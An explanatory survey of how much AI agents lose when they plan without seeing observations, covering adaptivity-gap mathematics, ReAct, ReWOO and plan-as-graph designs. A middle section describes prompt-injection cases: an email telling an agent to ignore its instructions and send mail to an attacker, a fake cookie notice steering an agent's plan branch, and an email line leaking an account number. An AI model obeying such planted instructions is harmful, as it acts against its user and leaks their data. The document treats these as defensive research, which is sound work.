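# What AI agents lose when they must plan without seeing the results of their actions

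## Planning with and without feedback

An AI agent is a language model, with its surrounding software, that takes actions in an environment to complete a task. The environment might be a company's code, a web browser, a mailbox or a kitchen with a robot in it. After each action the environment returns an observation, such as a file's contents, an error message or a screenshot. The agent usually reads each observation before choosing its next action. Some designers deliberately remove some or all of this feedback and have the agent decide its steps before it starts. Researchers disagree about how much the agent loses as a result.

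AI agents usually run in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the software can run for the model. The model outputs either a tool request or a final answer. If it outputs a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer.

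Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the presence and absence of feedback as two kinds of policy. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. Let o₀ be what the agent has in front of it at the start, including the user's request, and let aₜ and oₜ be the action and the observation at step t. Leaving out the reward signals that matter only in training, the history at step t is hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Then:

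- closed loop: π(aₜ | hₜ)
- open loop: π(aₜ | o₀)

A closed-loop agent chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far, while an open-loop agent chooses all its actions based on the information it starts with. An open-loop agent may still take many steps that produce observations, but its later actions don't depend on them. Li and colleagues give HuggingGPT as one example of an open-loop agent. This early agent planned its whole sequence of tasks from the user's first request.

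### From a fixed list to full feedback

Most designs that limit feedback fall between these extremes. To see how they differ, suppose an agent must open a door and knows four possible codes, one of which is correct. A sheet on a nearby wall shows the correct code, and the keypad accepts only one entry.

A *fixed list of steps* is purely open loop. The agent picks one of the four codes, types it, and succeeds one time in four. Adding the step "read the sheet" would not help, because the typing step cannot use the digits on the sheet. If the lock allowed four tries instead of one, a list that typed each code in turn would always open the door without any observation. Planning researchers call such a plan conformant, meaning that it works whatever state the world is in. Fixed actions also have commercial uses. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner,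 Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service chatbot that turns each request into one of a few preset actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and gets nothing back from the action it chose.

With a *fixed list with blanks*, the planner chooses the steps in advance and the software fills in some of the values as the plan runs. The plan "Read the sheet, then type whatever is on it" opens the door every time, although the planner never learns the code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose user wants today's schedule sent to the boss. The plan has two calls. The first reads the calendar, and the second sends an email to the boss's address with a blank body, which the software fills with the calendar entries. Strictly, a plan with blanks is not open loop, because the digits typed into the keypad depend on o₁, but the order and kind of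 the steps still depend only on o₀.

Now suppose the sheet reads "ask reception instead". The plan with a blank feeds those words to the keypad, and the door stays shut.

A *branching plan* contains tests and alternatives: if the sheet shows four digits, type them; if it refers visitors to someone, find that person, ask for the code and type the answer. This plan gets the agent through the door because the planner foresaw a referral, but it would fail if a notice said the door now takes badges. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, treated plans for robots with sensors as programs and required the planner to find a program that the robot would know at the outset would reach its goal. This is hard to do outside small worlds. When Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had language models write branching plans for tasks on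 a computer desktop without seeing the screen, the average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches. Roughly half of its parts were fallbacks that went unused in any given run.

Foresight matters less with *replanning after failure*, where the agent carries out its plan and goes back to the planner only when a check fails. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes its plan as Python code, divided into subgoals that each end with a test. When a test fails in the simulated household, the model receives a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three exchanges with the environment. The model then rewrites the plan, and the agent resumes from the point of failure. In one case the agent could not clean a lettuce because it was not standing at a sink, and the revised plan sent it to the sink first. At the door, the check "the sheet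 shows four digits" fails, and the planner receives the sheet's actual words and sends the agent to reception, even if the original plan did not include that step. The check must come before the typing, though, because an agent that discovers its mistake at the keypad has already used its only entry.

A planner that works from *filtered observations* chooses its steps one at a time, but a program or a second model handles the raw results and passes on only part of them. How much this helps depends on the filter. Costa and colleagues describe a planner that receives only the name of the variable in which the software has stored a result. It can send "the contents of the sheet" to the keypad, but it has no more information than the author of a plan with blanks. They also describe a less strict filter, in which a second model without any tools reads the stored text and answers the planner's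 questions with yes or no or an option from a short list. A planner that can ask "code, referral or neither?" can get the agent to reception. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) presents a desktop agent whose filter is close to the stricter of these. Its planner gets only a handle to each untrusted value, and the value must pass a check before the planner can use it.

Filtered observations rank above replanning after failure here because they reach the planner throughout the task, including when nothing has gone wrong. They do not always provide more information, since one full error report may be more informative than a dozen one-word answers.

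Under *full feedback* the planner reads the sheet itself and goes to reception. It also reads anything else that someone has written there.

The sheet can do two different jobs in this example. When it shows a code, it supplies a value for a step that the plan already contains. When it refers the agent to reception, it calls for a new decision. Costa and colleagues give this distinction a formal shape. Let D be the set of states in which the user's files, mail and so on might start, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t from state d. Setting aside the calls to the model itself, a task is data independent if

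⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

that is, if at least one sequence of tool calls, with a final response, solves the task from every possible starting state. Otherwise it is data dependent. If "type the contents of the sheet" counts as the same call whatever the digits are, the door task is data independent as long as every sheet shows a code. A single possible sheet with a referral on it makes the task data dependent.

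Some data-dependent tasks are harder than others to plan without feedback. A referral to reception is easy to foresee, and one extra branch covers it. Costa and colleagues also mention a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The steps then depend on what is on the list, and no reasonable number of branches written beforehand can cover every possibility. Foerster and colleagues accept that a planner kept away from untrusted data cannot solve tasks whose steps are set out in that data. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction between feedback that agrees with what the plan predicted and fills in a detail, and feedback that contradicts the prediction and forces a new plan. The underlying subject predates language models. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1977) combined a logic of what an agent knows with a logic of what it does.

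### Why designers withhold feedback

The main reason to have an agent plan without feedback is to protect it from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of the emails orders the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. A planner that never receives the email cannot follow that order. A person can also inspect and approve a complete plan before anything happens, whereas requests for confirmation at every sensitive step wear people down, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. An advance plan also makes the agent more predictable, because it lists every action the agent might take and other software can check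 that list. Sun and colleagues call open-loop systems cheap and simple, since the model need not run again after each step. But the plans that Foerster and colleagues tested, written once with all their branches, used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text in which models read, write and are billed) as the ordinary agent. A version that called the isolated planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

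Planning in advance limits what an injection can do but does not make it harmless. In the calendar example, a planted entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email that the boss receives. An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. When Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent followed the plan's branch for dismissing genuine notices and ended up on the attacker's site.

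The software must also enforce the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent with a fixed plan to look up an account number, read an email and show the user a summary. If the model that writes the summary can still fetch web pages, a line in the email can get it to send the account number in a request to an attacker's address. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that if the software withdraws every tool an injection could call, starting from the first untrusted read, the plan leaks nothing more than it would with a model that ignored injections. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single call.

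### Measuring the loss

The *feedback penalty* is the success rate with full feedback minus the success rate with feedback removed or limited, in percentage points. Suppose one sheet in ten refers the agent to reception, and an agent with full feedback always opens the door. The penalty is then 75 points for the fixed guess, 10 for the plan with a blank, and zero for a branching plan that includes the referral. If half of the sheets were referrals, the penalty would rise to 50 points for the plan with a blank and stay at 75 for the guess. The penalty therefore depends on the tasks as well as the design. It can also be negative. Although an ideal agent could ignore any observation it had no use for, a language model that obeys an instruction planted in an observation does worse than it would have without feedback.

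The *retained share* is the percentage of tasks solved with full feedback that the agent also solves without it. It differs from the ratio of the two success rates. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with feedback and 50 without, and 40 tasks are solved both ways. The penalty is 10 points and the ratio is 83%, but the retained share is 67%, because without feedback the agent failed 20 tasks it had solved with feedback and solved 10 others.

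Chance can also make the retained share misleadingly low. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks will solve about 50 of them, and if it runs again with full feedback, it will solve about 25 of those 50. Its retained share is then 50%, even though it had full feedback both times. Researchers can correct for this by running the full-feedback agent twice and using its repeat rate as the baseline.

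Many papers report *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k independent attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. An agent that guesses blindly at five doors, with a one in four chance of opening each, will open at least one 76% of the time. Pass@k overstates how well a design works unless someone can tell which attempt succeeded and failed attempts do no damage. Foerster and colleagues say that their pass@k scores are upper bounds in this sense. On 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve with ordinary feedback, their planner without a view of the screen solved 31 (28%) in a single attempt and 62 (57%) in five attempts. The paper's abstract reports the 57% figure.

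A fair comparison of planning with and without feedback changes only the feedback and keeps the model, tools, tasks, number of attempts, and budget of steps, tokens and time the same. Comparing two finished products does not do this, because they usually differ in their retry rules, their tool lists and the way their software trims a long conversation, and each of these can shift a score by as much as a missing observation might. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering tasks, under one standard set of agent software, and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The paper also reports a test of three models under three versions of agent software, with the same 100 tasks, step limit and timeouts. Changing the software moved a model's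 score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.

Comparisons of agents that plan with and without feedback should also hold human help fixed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined reports that strict defences against prompt injection cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The earlier studies had scored defended agents on what they finished with no human approvals, but compared them with undefended agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. The defended agents also worked under rules that blocked certain actions, which is a different handicap from missing an observation. Costa and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of hidden observations by switching those rules off in their own system. Their agent then completed 6.3% fewer tasks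 than an ordinary agent, although its planner could still read hidden values when it needed to.

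## The view that agents need continuous feedback

Many researchers think an agent should see the result of every action before it chooses the next one. Their most basic argument is that feedback cannot hurt an agent that can ignore it. Every fixed sequence of actions is also a closed-loop policy that takes those actions whatever the agent observes. The best closed-loop policy is therefore never worse than the best fixed sequence, and it is better whenever an observation could change which action is best.

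### The adaptivity gap

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, proposed a way to measure how much better. They studied a knapsack that holds a total size of 1. Each item has a known value and a random size, and the packer learns an item's size only by putting it in. Packing stops at the first item that does not fit, and that item earns nothing. A nonadaptive policy is an order for the items, chosen at the start. An adaptive policy chooses each item after seeing how much room is left. For a particular set of items I, let ADAPT(I) and NONADAPT(I) be the highest expected values that adaptive and nonadaptive policies can reach. Then

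ADAPT(I) ≥ NONADAPT(I),

because a fixed order is an adaptive policy that ignores the remaining room. The *adaptivity gap* is the largest ratio between the two over all possible sets of items:

adaptivity gap = sup ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I), taken over all I.

One of their examples has three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chance, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chance. No fixed order does better than 1, 2, 3. If item 1 turns out small, item 2 just fits and the packer earns 2. If item 1 turns out large, item 2 overflows and the packer earns 1, so the average is 1.5. An adaptive packer also starts with item 1 but, if it turns out large, tries item 3 next, which fits half the time. That raises the average to 1.75, which is 7/6 of the best fixed order's average.

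Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds 4, however the sizes vary. They also found a set of items for which it comes arbitrarily close to 5/4. In *Stochastic Knapsack*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) found a worse case, with a ratio of about 1.37, so the worst-case ratio lies between 1.37 and 4. They also studied a harsher version in which an overflow forfeits everything already packed, as when a drone's battery dies and it loses all the samples it has collected. In that version, the worst-case ratio lies between 2 and 8.47.

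Feedback can add only a limited amount in some other problems too. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) discusses placing sensors that each fail independently with some probability. Asadpour and colleagues had earlier shown that the best placement fixed in advance covers, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as much as the best adaptive placement. Sensor placement has diminishing returns, meaning that a new sensor adds less when more working sensors are already in place. Golovin and Krause call a problem adaptive submodular if it keeps this property as observations come in, so that an action's expected benefit never rises as the agent does and sees more.

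Many agent tasks lack this property. In the previous section's locked-door example, typing a code is far more likely to work after reading the sheet. With n possible codes instead of four, an agent that reads the sheet succeeds n times as often as one that follows a fixed list of actions, so the ratio has no upper limit. A plan with a blank for the code would close this gap, but not if the sheet named one of n different procedures.

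When plans are compared by the number of actions they need to finish a task, rather than by the value they earn, the ratio can grow without limit even in adaptive submodular problems. Golovin and Krause prove this for the task of finding a threshold among n positions. Suppose a program has 1,000 successive versions, and a programmer wants to find the version at which a fault may have entered and stayed. A programmer who chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the possibilities each time by testing the middle version, and needs at most ten tests. A list of tests fixed in advance must include all 1,000 versions to guarantee an answer. If it skipped version 400, it could not distinguish a fault that entered at version 400 from one that entered at 401. Even a programmer who works down a fixed list and stops as soon as the answer is clear needs at least 125 tests on average. The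 ratio grows in proportion to n/log n.

This is the strongest form of the mathematical case, because agents do a lot of debugging and searching for information. But the results describe the worst case, and they don't show how often real tasks resemble the search for the fault rather than the knapsack problem.

### Branwen's argument

The essayist Gwern Branwen extends the argument from acting to learning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to a proposal, associated with Holden Karnofsky, that developers build advanced AI as a tool. A tool AI computes and displays an answer, and people decide whether to act on it, as a driver does with a suggested route, whereas an agent AI takes the actions itself.

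Branwen gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can act as a tool by only communicating, so it matches the tool where other actions are useless and can beat it where they help. He adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

His more original claim is that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking. The same methods that select actions in the world can select which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, and which data to request next. A medical trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. In some simple learning problems, a system that picks its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε) to reach an error rate of ε, while one that takes examples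 as they come needs a number proportional to 1/ε. Both need less data because each answer shows where to look next, as with the faulty program.

Branwen also expects competition to favor agents, because users want outcomes rather than advice, and a person who must approve each decision slows everything down. If approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process.

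His distinction differs somewhat from the one between closed and open loops. An open-loop agent still acts without anyone's approval, and a tool may learn a lot from its users, as he points out about Google Maps, which constantly receives traffic data. Only his argument about information carries over to open-loop planning. A planner that must commit to a plan at the start cannot use one answer to choose the next question.

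One of Branwen's own examples supports occasional feedback more than continuous feedback. In queueing theory, people who join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues wait far less than people who join one queue at random, but choosing among three or more shortens the wait only a little further. Barak and Talgam-Cohen similarly found that, in the version of the knapsack problem where an overflow loses everything, a single look at the knapsack can raise the best expected value by a factor of up to 1.69. They also note that repeated follow-up questions to an AI agent take time and money, and that each one often adds little.

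### Errors over many steps

Feedback also lets an agent repair its own mistakes, even in a task that holds no surprises. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, and any mistake ruins the result. If the agent never looks back, its chance of success is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With 50 steps and an error rate of 2%, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance becomes

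(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If it repairs four mistakes in five, the effective error rate falls to 0.4% per step and the chance of success rises to 82%.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real mistakes often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 4% error rate at each step, the average is still 2%, but the agent completes 56% of the tasks without any repairs. In that case, the calculation overstates what an agent loses by not seeing the results of its actions.

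Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Branwen cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell about systems that learn by copying good examples. Once such a system leaves the situations in its examples, it may be unable to return to them, and its losses can grow with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 2% over 50 steps, independent mistakes affect one step on average. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the average is about 19. These systems can already observe their current situation, so observation alone does not prevent the problem. They also need practice in recovering, which Branwen considers a reason to train AI systems on the results of their own actions.

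Repairs can go wrong. If the agent in the example also breaks one correct step in a hundred by trying to fix it, its chance of success falls from 82% to about 50%. Feedback helps with errors only if the agent can tell a real problem from a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues use concepts from control engineering to argue that agents need continuous feedback. They treat the model as an open-loop component that receives information only through the surrounding software, and the software as the controller that closes the loop. They define control lag as the number of steps between the software detecting a fault and a correction reaching the model, during which the agent keeps building on the mistake. They accept that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but argue that no model upgrade makes up for missing feedback.

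Zhang and colleagues' claim is too strong for ordinary mistakes. A model that errs on 0.4% of steps and repairs nothing does just as well over 50 steps as one that errs on 2% and repairs four out of five mistakes. They have a stronger case when information is missing, because even a very capable model cannot work out what is written on a sheet it has not read.

### ReAct

Most agents now follow a design that owes much to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier work had mostly treated the two separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer without consulting any outside source, while other systems had models choose actions without writing any reasoning.

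ReAct expands the agent's set of actions from A, the actions it can take in its environment, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L, called a *thought*, changes nothing in the environment and produces no observation, but it becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next step.

Suppose the agent is asked which of two magazines started first. It writes a thought that it should look up the first magazine and then the second. It searches Wikipedia for the first magazine and receives the opening five sentences of the page, or a list of five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. It notes the founding date in a thought, does the same for the second magazine, compares the dates in another thought and gives its answer. If the opening sentences don't include the date, the agent can look for a particular word on the page or try a different search.

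In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues got Google's large model PaLM-540B to do this by putting a few handwritten examples in its prompt, without training it. They used six examples for HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, whose claims must be labeled as supported, refuted or undecided. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

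| Method | Uses Wikipedia | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, majority of 21 attempts | No | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and majority voting | Sometimes | 35.1 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat acting alone on both sets, but the comparison doesn't measure the value of feedback, because the acting-only agent also received every observation and lacked only the thoughts. The same is true of the paper's larger and better-known gains. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, ReAct completed 71% of tasks with its best prompt and the acting-only agent completed 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct completed 40.0% and the acting-only agent 30.1%. These gains measure the effect of written reasoning, and a later critique attributed much of ReAct's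 success to how closely its examples resembled the test tasks. Yao and colleagues also tested a version in ALFWorld whose thoughts only restated what the agent could see and what it still had to do. That version completed 53% of tasks and often failed because it lost track of which subgoal came next.

The relevant comparison for feedback is between ReAct and reasoning alone. The feedback penalty, as defined in the previous section, was 4.6 points on FEVER. It was minus 2 points on HotpotQA, meaning the model did slightly better without looking anything up.

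Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA answers, 50 right and 50 wrong each from reasoning alone and from ReAct, which lets the model look things up as it reasons. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Often the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

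The best scores came from systems that used feedback selectively. On FEVER, the model first answered 21 times from memory and consulted Wikipedia only if no answer came up at least half the time. This method scored 64.6, compared with 60.9 when the model always used Wikipedia.

Yao and colleagues also trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful runs. This training moved ReAct from the worst of four methods for these models to the best, so the models benefited from observations only after learning how to use them.

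### Models trained to reason between actions

Developers now train models to reason between actions, where ReAct relied on examples in the prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company MiniMax, calls the method interleaved thinking. If rₜ is the reasoning at step t, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation that follows it, a run has the form

(r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …).

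The model writes each reasoning step rₜ after reading everything before it, including its own earlier reasoning. At each turn it reviews what it knows, settles on a plan, acts, and compares the result with what it expected. MiniMax contrasts this with two other designs. In one, the model reasons only before the first action, so it cannot adapt to what it finds. In the other, it reasons at every step, but the software deletes its earlier reasoning each time, so it must work out its plans and partial conclusions again.

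Most published tests compare keeping the earlier reasoning with deleting it. MiniMax (2025) reported these scores for its M2 model:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² | Customer service | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Hard web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 75.7 | 67.9 |

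*The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists software engineering among the tasks that benefit most, but the 2025 figures show the smallest gain there. Part of the loss may also come from putting the model in a situation it was not trained for.

Other tests had similar results, with smaller effects where they give figures. *DeepTool* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning helped on all seven of its benchmarks. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), keeping it added about 2–5% on a test of tool use over several turns. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) instead tested a system on visual puzzles after removing the scratchpad where one part of the system reasoned. The share of puzzles solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, while the cost fell by 32%.

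Reasoning between actions also matters in training. *PRIOR* (2026) removed the intermediate reasoning from demonstrations used to teach a model to use tools. This made the model less accurate after further training by trial and error, even when the total amount of reasoning before tool calls stayed about the same. The paper also compared the accuracy of a model trained on fuller reasoning when its tools were on and when they were off. Tools raised accuracy on all five benchmarks, but by only 1.18 points overall. Only this tool comparison removes the feedback itself. The others remove reasoning but leave every observation in place, so they show how agents use feedback but do not measure what an agent would lose without it.

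Keeping an agent's earlier reasoning does not always help. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports tests in open-ended conversation, including emotional support, bargaining and appeals for donations. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average score on three of the four tasks and raised it only for bargaining. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted all of an agent's past reasoning but kept its actions and observations. On 80 tasks, the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 and token use fell by 63%. Most of the improvement came from the 20 security tasks, while the score on the 20 coding tasks hardly changed.

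Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the agent's conclusions are stored. When they replayed the same situations with all the past reasoning deleted, the score fell from 0.872 to 0.675. But once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, deleting its reasoning had no effect. Past reasoning is therefore worth keeping when it contains a plan or conclusion that the agent can't read from a file.

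The researchers also removed an observation from the agent's history, an error message it had received after running a command. With the message, the agent went straight to editing the code, but without it, the agent ran another command and got the same error again. This is a single case, but it shows an agent coping better with losing its earlier reasoning than with losing an observation. The agent recovered only because it could still act and see the result, whereas an open-loop agent would have carried on with its plan.

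### Why a real agent can do worse with feedback

The formal argument compares the best closed-loop policy with the best fixed sequence, and nobody builds either. Dean and colleagues point out that the adaptivity gap is defined without regard to whether anyone can find the best policy. Even in the knapsack problem, describing that policy in full may need a decision tree that grows exponentially with the number of items. Golovin and Krause show that, without diminishing returns, no efficient algorithm can guarantee getting close to the best adaptive policy, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The best fixed plan can also be very hard to find, so this difficulty does not by itself favor open-loop agents. But it does mean that we cannot tell from the inequality between the best policies whether a particular model will do better with feedback or without it.

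The argument also requires an agent that can ignore unhelpful information, and language models are poor at this. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) reports that models reason worse about a problem in a conversation than when they get it on its own. Merely having tool descriptions in the context lowered their scores, though the study could not determine whether this was because the models had two jobs to do at once or simply had more text to read. Telling the models to take more time over questions that need reasoning helped some of them, but a large gap remained. An agent that sees every observation works in much the same conditions, with tool descriptions at the top of its context and a history that grows at every step.

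Observations can also mislead an agent, as prompt injections and the useless search results in ReAct do. The formal argument is correct that an agent could follow a policy of ignoring them, but the model was not following it.

People who favor continuous feedback can reply that a model that misuses observations needs better training, not fewer observations. Results from the smaller PaLM models support this, since training on 3,000 examples took ReAct from the worst method to the best. The reply is less convincing for prompt injection. A model can learn to recover from a search result that happens to be useless, but an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets past whatever the model has learned.

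## The view that most tasks can be planned in advance

Other researchers think that agents rarely need full feedback, because the steps can usually be worked out from the request, and what the agent reads along the way fills in those steps without changing them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take this position on an email and calendar assistant. They consider it very unlikely that the choice and order of its actions should depend on text from outsiders, so they expect that planning in advance would barely limit the assistant in most uses if the plan is flexible enough. Suppose a user wants to tell regular collaborators about a vacation. The plan can be to identify them from recent meetings and email and then write to them all, even though their names and number aren't known when the plan is made.

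A fixed plan also gives people and software something to check. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, argues that the usual agent loop does not. If an agent must edit some code before testing it, only the text in the model's context records that order, and nothing stops the model from getting it wrong. Nothing limits how often it retries a failed step either, and if it changes its plan halfway, there is no reliable record of which plan each action followed. Wei found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used such a loop. Wei proposes instead a plan that stays fixed until the software issues a new version, which it may do only after retries and local repairs have failed. Wei reports no experiments on this design and accepts that a more flexible system suits exploratory work better. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*,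 also recommend separating planning from execution to make agents more secure and predictable.

The view is strongest on security, because no message can add a step to a plan that the software has already fixed. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that general-purpose agents built on language models could offer reliable guarantees, and preferred to restrict what an agent can do rather than depend on its judgement.

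### Plans with placeholders

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, tested advance planning on questions that need several facts. The name stands for "reasoning without observation". One of their questions, written in 2023, asks whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives is older than the previous year's Speaker. The agent has that year's State of the Union address and a search engine, and it could proceed like this:

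1. The *planner* writes every step at once and gives each future result a label. #E1 will be the Speaker named in the speech, #E2 the Speaker in 2022, #E3 the result of a search for the age of #E1, and #E4 the result of a search for the age of #E2.
2. The *workers*, which are tools such as the search engine, carry out the steps. The software replaces each label with the actual result, so the third step searches for a real name.
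3. The *solver*, a separate call to the model, reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

This is the fixed list with blanks from the locked-door example, except that the model sees the observations at the end, when it can no longer act on them.

The design saves tokens because a ReAct agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose the instructions and question take c tokens, the worked examples take s, and each of k steps adds x tokens of reasoning, action and result. Simplifying Xu and colleagues' formulas, the model reads about

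- ReAct: k(c + s) + x · k(k − 1)/2
- ReWOO: 2c + s + kx

With c = 500, s = 1,000 and x = 300, a five-step task takes 10,500 tokens under ReAct and 3,500 under ReWOO. A 20-step task takes 87,000 tokens under ReAct and 8,000 under ReWOO. ReWOO saves less money when the provider charges less for text the model has already processed.

Xu and colleagues compared the two designs using GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, the better of two scores for the same model without tools, and the average number of tokens per question.

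| Benchmark | ReAct | ReWOO | No tools | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 40.8 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 59.4 | 66.6 | 80.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.0 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQA (school physics) | 64.1 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
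| SportsUnderstanding (sports facts) | 58.6 | 61.3 | 68.0 | 1,720 | 854 |
| State of the Union questions | 64.8 | 70.2 | 60.8 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

The feedback penalty was negative on all seven sets. On the first six, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 4.4%, but the average calculated from the scores in the table is 2.6 percentage points.

To find out why ReWOO did better, the researchers read 100 wrong HotpotQA answers from each design. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. When one tool returned nothing useful, ReAct often tried a second, then went back to the first, and continued until it ran out of room. ReWOO more often failed because a tool did not find information its plan relied on, such as a person's age in a Wikipedia extract. This happened in 29 of its wrong answers and 20 of ReAct's. But when the researchers made every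 tool reply that it had found no evidence, ReWOO's score fell to 13.2, while ReAct's fell to zero.

These results are weaker evidence about the value of feedback than they seem. Eighteen of ReAct's 100 failures came from hitting GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens, and current models accept far longer inputs. On three of the six public benchmarks, the model did better without tools, so those benchmarks are poor tests of how much observations help. The results do show that a weak model can lose more by misreading observations than it gains from them.

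Another advantage of a separate planner is that developers can train it on plans alone, because its plans contain no tool results. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,000 plans that had led GPT-3.5 to correct answers. As the planner, this model matched GPT-3.5, which they describe as 25 times larger, on three benchmarks.

They also describe a task where the method fails. An agent in the simulated household of ALFWorld must put a vase in a safe. The vase could be in any of 26 other places in the room, and the planner can't know which. A fixed plan has to visit all 26. If there is one vase and every place is equally likely, an agent that looks as it goes will find it after checking 13 or 14 places on average.

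### Plans as graphs

ReWOO carries out its steps one after another, even when they don't depend on each other. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMCompiler, which runs independent steps at the same time, using a technique borrowed from compilers, the software that translates programs for a computer. In one example, the user wants to know how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes three tasks: $1 searches for Microsoft's value, $2 searches for Apple's, and $3 does the arithmetic with $1 and $2. The tasks form a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow runs from each task to every task that uses its result, and no path leads back to where it began. A simple program sends out $1 and $2 together because neither needs the other's result. When both results arrive, the program inserts them into $3 and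 sends that out too.

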